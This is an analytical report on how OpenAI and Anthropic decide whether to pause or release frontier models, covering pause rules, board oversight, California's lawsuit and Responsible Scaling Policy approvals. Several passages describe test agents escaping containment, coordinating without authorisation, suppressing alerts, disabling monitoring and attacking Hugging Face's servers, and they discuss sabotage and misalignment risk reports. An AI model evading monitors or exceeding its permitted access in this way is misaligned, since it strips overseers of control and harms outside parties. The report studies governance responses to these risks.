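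The rule covers only alarms of the highest severity, and OpenAI might have rated the June 27 alarm lower because it concerned a network scan. If the rule had covered that alarm, the run should have paused, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is writing severity criteria that include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both would describe what responders saw in June, but the rule will apply to them only if OpenAI gives them the highest rating.

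Staff will also need to agree on what counts as a "false" alarm, because an alarm during a hacking test may correctly detect an attack that the testers asked for. If responders can dismiss such an alarm because agents are supposed to attack things, they could reach the same conclusion as the staff did in June. The 30-minute limit also doesn't apply to restarts, so it would not have prevented the one on July 7. OpenAI has promised separate rules for restarts.

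It is also unclear how binding the rule is. SecurityWeek reported that responders are "required" to pause, but OpenAI says they are "expected" to. The company is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

The new process should be much faster than the response on July 19. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for tracking and stopping models, says a model's output must end within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. On July 11, agents took about eleven and a half hours to go from extracting Hugging Face's secrets to running commands on its servers. An hour's delay would have been short enough to interrupt them if an alarm had sounded.

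### What the rule costs

A rule to stop when in doubt will interrupt some harmless work. As with a release, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on whether the expected harm exceeds the cost of delay. As a hypothetical example, suppose a pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and lost time, and would prevent $10 million of damage if the alarm were real. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.5%, so the company would break even with 199 false alarms for each real one.

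The calculation leaves out the effect on the people answering the pages. An engineer woken for the hundredth false alarm may be quick to dismiss the next one, and research teams that keep losing work will press for a stricter definition of "severe". Reducing false alarms therefore also protects the rule. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated checks that run before humans respond. The first looks for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity, and later layers use AI to review and investigate what it finds.

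According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI is paying for the computing power all this checking needs instead of charging customers for it, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said that whether it lasts would depend partly on market pressure. The budget will be hard to defend after a year without incidents, because managers see the cost of monitoring every month but may never see the attacks it prevents.

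The rule also depends on agents being unable to suppress alerts, because staff cannot start the 30-minute clock until they receive one. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state argues that the company's practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the public, and that its safety promises were deceptive. The state wants the court to order changes to those practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from them, and impose civil penalties.

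The Attorney General of California, in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

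OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report says the company learned of it from its own July 19 alert and that it informed Hugging Face.

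Showing that an event was foreseeable takes more than showing that it was possible. The events of May and June support the view that OpenAI could have foreseen another escape, especially after agents had reached the internet once. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking a particular company. But the court may not need to accept that such an attack was foreseeable to find that OpenAI should have paused.

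If California wins, OpenAI will bear more of the cost of harm to outsiders, and the next person who must choose between a delay and a risk will have a stronger financial reason to stop. But the suit could also make companies more reluctant to record warnings or let outsiders examine their failures. METR's investigators had a similar worry about their own report. They acknowledged that this worry influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

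## OpenAI's board committee: the power to delay a release

OpenAI's managers and engineers decided for themselves what to do about Astra and the July tests, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the formal power to overrule them. The SSC is a small group of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own policy would allow it, and its chair has testified that it has twice formally requested a delay. However, its members work part-time and depend heavily on the company for information about its models.

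### From advice to a power to halt

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, shortly after the company began training its next leading model. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it. The other members were five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days, so Altman and people who worked for him were reviewing processes he was in charge of.

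Altman left the committee in September 2024. Observers saw this as giving it more independence, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee. A board resolution of September 15, 2024 set out its authority.

The committee gained legal backing a year later, when OpenAI wanted a new corporate structure to make raising money easier. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise nonprofits. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

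In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments. The nonprofit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth $130 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

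### The committee's powers

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI set out the committee's powers in a memorandum:

- *Information.* The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and anything further they get about safety and security.
- *Review.* The committee oversees how OpenAI and the affiliates it controls handle safety when they develop and deploy models.
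- *Approval.* A contract between the Foundation and the company is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- *Halting.* The committee can require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

The committee has more power to delay a release if its approval is required, because the release then waits while members are undecided. If it can only halt releases, a release goes ahead unless members act in time. The contract should settle which power the committee has, but OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its terms when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September 2026. Kolter has referred in testimony to a "final review" of models, which suggests that releases normally wait for the committee.

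In either case, the committee has much more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise.

The memorandum makes the committee's authority hard to remove quietly, but not permanent. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to that authority, but does not need permission. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public.

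### Directors who may consider only the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. Under OpenAI's agreements with the two states, however, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also applies to SSC members' decisions.

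The rule is very cautious if taken literally. In the earlier example, a delay costing $100 million would prevent $10 billion of harm. Suppose that $80 million of the cost is profit lost by shareholders and $20 million is benefit lost by the public. A director who ignores the lost profit should wait whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.2%, whereas the threshold is 1% for society and 10% for the company.

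A director can reach a less cautious answer without breaking the rule in several ways. A delay might let a less careful rival take the lead, and a director could count that as damage to the mission. A director could also argue that a fall in OpenAI's value harms the public, because the Foundation's shares in the company pay for its charitable work. Because the Foundation is itself a stockholder, it isn't obvious whether the rule excludes that argument. Such arguments are hard to check, and directors who want to release a model will probably find them persuasive.

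The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The phrase surely covers releasing a model despite doubts about its safeguards, but it may not cover promising customers a launch date, even though that promise makes a later delay harder.

### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The public learned more only because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman and the company. Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript later quoted in Not For Private Gain. He added that many other times the committee asked for information or more data before its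 final review, which also delayed the model. He testified that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that the committee does more than endorse the company's plans. Shortly after the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that the nonprofit has done so.

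The strength of that evidence depends on details that OpenAI has not disclosed. Kolter's description would fit a committee that held back a dangerous model for a month, or one that waited two days for a missing test result. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for a delay that would cost the company much.

The committee's requests for data may be as important as its formal requests. A director who suspects that the evidence is thin, but cannot show that a model is dangerous, can ask for another test without accusing anyone of recklessness, and the release is delayed until the results are in.

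The committee did not halt Astra. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported on the day of the release that OpenAI considered the model better than Anthropic's most advanced ones, so delaying it further would have been expensive. If the approval right works as the memorandum describes, the release implies that the committee was satisfied, or at least chose not to object. The release does not show whether members asked for more evidence or set conditions during the four weeks after OpenAI's first finding.

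OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 because its researchers had raised concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

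OpenAI publicly credited its researchers, not the committee, with prompting this delay. The committee may still have influenced the decision, because managers who expect directors to reject a model have a reason to withdraw it first. A veto that works this way leaves no record of its use. But managers might also have delayed the model if the committee had not existed.

### Overlapping boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman sits on both. A director who votes at the Foundation to halt a release therefore usually must deal with the commercial consequences at the company's next board meeting, with many of the same colleagues. To address this, the agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

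The advantage of sitting on both boards is that directors learn about the company's plans early. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings is meant to give him the same knowledge without the conflict of interest.

Some directors have other business ties to OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that each runs a company that is an important enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. A large customer may well want the newest model soon, though it won't necessarily want a risky one released.

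The agreements required a second Foundation director from outside the company's board by late October 2026, and OpenAI appears to have met that deadline several weeks early. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which fits the requirement, though the Foundation did not explicitly describe him as the required second director.

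Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also evaluated advanced models for the US government. His experience is relevant to a concern that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, raised at the Musk trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she worried that the directors who joined after the board briefly removed Altman in 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

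Christiano is also unusually worried about losing control of AI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published on September 9, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these figures subjective and did not claim to have a precise model for them. He thinks neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

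A member with these views will probably demand stronger evidence before a release than a director who thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely. But he is one member of a committee, and he joined after Astra went on sale. He also has a government post, in which he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### A committee without known staff

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's role, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired several people to run its grant programmes.

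Staff would matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, a director who reads a summary of Astra's biology scores needs to know how much Astra's refusals affected the results. Somebody has to read the full results to notice this. If the company's employees do all the reading, they also choose which doubts reach the committee.

The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Employees seconded from the company would still depend on it for their careers, so they would only partly substitute for staff whom the committee hired itself.

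Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently in trial testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, and a nonprofit can oversee safety without doing research. Still, his description was odd, because the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases.

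The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had not published the first one by early September 2026, but the anniversary of the restructuring was still several weeks away. The memorandum does not require the report to list the committee's decisions. OpenAI has some good reasons for discretion, since a detailed account of a delay might reveal a weakness that attackers could use, and directors may speak more freely in private. But it could publish the number and length of the delays, with a general reason for each, at little risk.

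### Two earlier failures of review

Directors can make little use of a right to approve releases if they don't know a release is happening or are told it needs no review. Two events from before the SSC existed illustrate these problems. Press accounts often conflate the two events, although they involved different models and different people.

The first concerned Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before use, but Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it.

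The SSC's powers might not prevent a repeat, because they cover OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which don't include Microsoft, a shareholder. The committee could insist that OpenAI withhold a model from partners until it finishes its own review, but it would need to know that a partner was about to use the model.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, is about what Altman told his colleagues. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His reply is an opinion about how boards should behave, not evidence that the events happened as Molo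 described them.

Natasha McCauley, a former director who voted to remove Altman in 2023, described the board's general problem more directly. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in a recorded deposition. Altman rejected attacks on his honesty, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" in testimony reported by Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

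The episode revealed a weakness in the old arrangement, regardless of whether the court settled who was right. If directors rely on the person who wants to release a model to tell them whether it needs a review, they cannot easily detect a mistake, let alone a lie. A committee that reviews every major release avoids this particular problem because it does not have to ask whether a review is required.

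This arrangement does not avoid the problem that arose in July 2026. The early warnings did not reach even the leaders handling the server failure, so a committee of part-time directors probably did not hear of them, though OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, and the models involved were still being tested. It can also require safeguards during development, but that could have helped only if it had done so weeks earlier. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

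### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who test and monitor models are often the first to raise warnings. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who did this work or supported it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

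News of the dismissals broke on October 1. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but gave no specifics.

The three fired researchers published a four-page letter on October 8. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information*, which had reported that a technique behind the model might make it harder to monitor. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to honour its commitment to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting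 other auditors.

Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- *Korbak* reported being told in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- *Wang* reported being told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so.
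- *Balesni* believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter describes him as having removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company that handles dangerous technology has to enforce its rules on confidential information, including against safety staff, and most employers would treat unauthorised reading of an executive's email as serious. OpenAI may also have privacy reasons for not publishing the details. But it invited METR to investigate and made Korbak the contact, so if he went too far, his colleagues need to know where the limit was, and they cannot learn that from a general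 statement about trust.

The effect on warnings depends on what the remaining employees believe, whichever side is right. If a concern had to pass through three people to reach the committee, and each passed it on 80% of the time, about half of all concerns would arrive. If fear of dismissal lowered that 80% to 60%, only about a fifth would. The committee would see fewer problems, which would look to it much like an improvement in safety.

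These numbers are invented, and there is no public measure of how much the dismissals have discouraged anyone. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra three days before the news broke, which is evidence that its researchers could still raise concerns and change a decision. But after the dismissals, Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

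The SSC is well placed to reduce the uncertainty. It could examine the evidence in confidence and tell staff whether it supported the dismissals, without publishing anyone's personnel file. It could also let researchers contact it directly, without going through the managers in between. Employees would still need to trust the committee to protect them, but for now most members of its parent board also sit on the board of the company that employs them.

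## Anthropic: joint approval by the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the board usually hears about the decision afterwards. The RSO is a member of staff who runs the company's policy on catastrophic risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the same decision alone. Requiring a second person's approval should make careless approvals rarer, but how much it helps depends on who that person is and what they would lose by refusing.

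### How a Risk Report gets approved

The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy centres on the Risk Report, a long public document about the dangers of the company's models and its protections against them. A report goes through four steps:

1. *Draft.* Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the report.
2. *Criticism.* The company asks staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too.
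3. *Approval.* The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the comments. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it.
4. *Notification.* The two executives send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects part of its board.

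The fourth step is useful because it lets directors see which criticisms the executives overrode. But directors see those criticisms only after the approval, when objecting means trying to reverse a decision.

For each threat, the report must estimate the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no numerical limit, so the approvers have to interpret estimates expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

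Suppose that such a model would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, and that "somewhat likely" means 60%. An approver who takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% accepts a 0.8% risk of catastrophe, while one who takes it to mean 10% accepts a 4% risk. These numbers are invented, but two careful people could sign the same sentence with either meaning of "very unlikely" in mind.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release, and each report describes the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. The approval therefore often covers models that customers already use. When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks. The RSO has to approve relevant releases between reports, but the policy requires staff criticism and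 notice to the board only for the periodic report. This schedule gives Anthropic time to write a more thorough report, but it also means that a critic may not convince everyone of a flaw in the reasoning until months after the model went on sale.

### When the board and the trust must approve

The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. For example, a company might concede that a model could help attackers but argue that they can already get the same help elsewhere.

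A stronger check makes sense here because every developer can point to the others to justify its own risk, and a group of companies could accept a very high total risk while each truthfully described its own contribution as small. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

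The exception's weak point is that the people whose power it limits have the first say on whether it applies. The additional analysis applies if Anthropic determines that the risk from the whole industry's systems is high, and the additional approvals apply if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision. The RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy's terms. The decision-makers can therefore keep the decision to themselves by concluding that the absolute risk is low.

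According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, two of the report's four threat ratings worsened but stayed "low". The rating for automated research also stayed "low", though Anthropic seemed less sure of it.

The trust also depends on the board to keep its veto. The chief executive and RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", so the board could remove the veto even if the trust objected. But it would have to do so publicly, and the trust elects some of the directors.

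### Outside review and its terms

Since version 3.2 of the policy (April 2026), the LTBT has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, public or private, and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also arrange a review if a report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each determine that the redactions remove such information.

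Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not depend on AI companies for their survival. They see nearly everything in the report and have 30 days to comment. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

The trust did not use its power on the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz noted this at the time in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* and thought the trust should at least request a review of the next report. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

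Anthropic gave the report to the evaluator METR on less generous terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They described the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

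METR had much better access to Anthropic's data in a second project, on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, but readers got less of what the reviewers saw. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a company accelerates its research could help a less careful rival do the same. Still, the public has to take METR's word for its conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

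### What staff can report

Anthropic shares each complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. All staff with ordinary clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Until July 2026 they received the complete report, but the company narrowed access because, as its workforce grew, some information relevant to risk had become too sensitive to share so widely.

Employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic has to investigate promptly and tell the board about all reports every quarter, including those it finds baseless. In the policy, Anthropic promises protection from retaliation, and it may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. In March 2026, Anthropic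 announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation before they decide whether to report it.

On paper, a warning about a breach of the policy can reach the board without passing through the executives who made the decision. An employee who accepts that Anthropic followed every step but thinks it read the evidence too optimistically can't use that channel and has to rely on the comments that accompany the Risk Report. The yearly review by an outside firm also checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were good.

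### How much a second signature adds

Requiring two approvals in effect gives each executive a veto, though the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. The veto helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly approve 40% of the releases that ought to wait. If their errors are independent, both would approve only 16% of those releases. If they always err together, because they trust the same staff and want the same things, both would still approve 40%. Requiring two approvals can also block more safe releases. If each person would needlessly block 10% of them, and their errors are again independent, the pair would block 19%.

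Requiring a second executive's approval is therefore a better safeguard against one executive's mistake than against an incentive both share. The policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". It sets no term of office and does not specify who appoints or removes the RSO, so nothing in it prevents the chief executive from replacing one who refuses to sign. It also does not bar the RSO from holding another post. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it gave the position to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

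A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, and a chief scientist understands the evidence, so both roles help in an argument with a chief executive. But someone who helps lead the company's research has reasons to want that research to continue, and founders usually own a lot of stock.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, a 0.1% holding is worth $1.5 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 2%, its owner would lose $30 million on paper.

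If the chief executive and the RSO both own large stakes, they stand to lose from delay and from harm in much the same proportions. They would therefore tend to agree on how much evidence of risk justifies waiting, even if each reads that evidence honestly and independently. The LTBT has no such stake, but it votes only under the marginal-risk exception.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards because of a doubt

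Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a rule can work well under uncertainty. The company could not rule out that the model had reached its biological weapons threshold, which concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. It therefore released the model with stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since October 2024 the policy had also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's staff therefore had to show that Opus 4 was safely short of being able to help someone build a weapon. When they couldn't, the stronger safeguards followed, even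 without proof that the model had that ability.

Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 seven months earlier, when its teams were already building the protections. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), closer checks on users who need an exemption, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security for the model itself. A company that has them ready can treat a model as dangerous when it is unsure, and still sell it. If Anthropic had started building them only in May 2025, the same uncertainty would have meant a long delay, and its executives would have had a much stronger reason to find the evidence reassuring.

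The company also relaxed the standard days before it had to meet it. Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, did not require ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. The argument is reasonable for biology, but the timing will make it hard to convince outsiders that the deadline had no influence.

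The decision also did not guarantee that the protections would stay in place. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that its classifiers had an unnoticed eleven-month gap, and it retrospectively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Two executives can approve a release because of a safeguard and not know later that part of it isn't working.

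### Claude Opus 4.6: a judgement and a substitute

In February 2026 Anthropic faced the harder question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. One concern was that a model doing this much of the company's research could, if it had harmful goals, interfere with the training or testing of its successors. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from misalignment and explained how it had reduced them.

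On February 10, Anthropic announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 had not crossed the line. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". This is because a short test can measure whether a model writes a working program, but not whether it could do a junior colleague's job for months, which requires judgement about what to try next.

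In addition to making the determination, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 the same day. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. METR (2026) reviewed the report the following month, using the model's system card, outside research, its own estimates of how long a software task the model could complete, and evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

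This was a clever way to handle an unclear threshold. The report did much of what would have been required if Opus 4.6 had been found to cross the threshold, so a wrong finding would have mattered less. Other developers could do the same wherever meeting a threshold's requirements takes less work than arguing over whether a model has reached it. The approach would not have helped if crossing the threshold had meant withholding the model, because a company cannot partly withhold a release as a precaution while it decides.

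Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The current version no longer has the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic had trouble showing Opus 4.6 was below. Its threshold for automated research is met by either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that probably results from automation. The company now covers the dangers of less capable but misaligned models in its regular Risk Reports, so the work that the old threshold triggered has become routine.

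The first of these reports argued that catastrophic risk from automated research by Opus 4.6, or by a less capable Anthropic model, was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR was criticising the argument, not finding that the risk was high. It published the original review and an updated one in May, and the updated one described changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The review seems to have improved the reasoning, but it could not delay Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, and the policy gives reviewers no power to delay a release.

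### Claude Mythos Preview: a danger outside the thresholds

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it only to selected organisations. Restricting access is among the most costly precautions that a company selling access to its models can take. The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy do not explain the decision, because they cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. Mowshowitz called this omission "odd, even now" when he reviewed the August report.

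Anthropic's leaders can thus be stricter than their policy requires. But a future chief executive could release an equally capable hacking model without crossing any of the policy's thresholds. OpenAI, by contrast, has a written cybersecurity threshold, which it applied to Astra.

### The end of the promise to pause

The change that most affected these decisions came with version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the more demanding recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them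 unilaterally".

The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The developer that stops also loses its ability to study advanced models and influence the others. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

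In the earlier model, this argument concerns *r*, the fraction of the harm that waiting would prevent. If rivals would soon release something just as dangerous, *r* could easily be too low to justify a delay. On Anthropic's argument, *r* could even be negative, meaning that a pause by the most careful company would make everyone less safe.

The argument is sound but incomplete. *r* is hard to estimate, and a company that wants to proceed has a strong incentive to estimate it low. Rivals can reason in the same way, and then all of them continue even though each might have preferred that everyone stop. A pause may also do more than temporarily remove one model from the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt a responsible practice because it helps Anthropic attract staff and customers. If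 he is right, a pause by a leading developer could lead others to slow down, in which case *r* is larger than the policy's argument assumes.

In place of the old promise, an appendix makes commitments that depend on competitors:

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* If it has, or is about to have, a model over the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it stops believing that its lead is significant.
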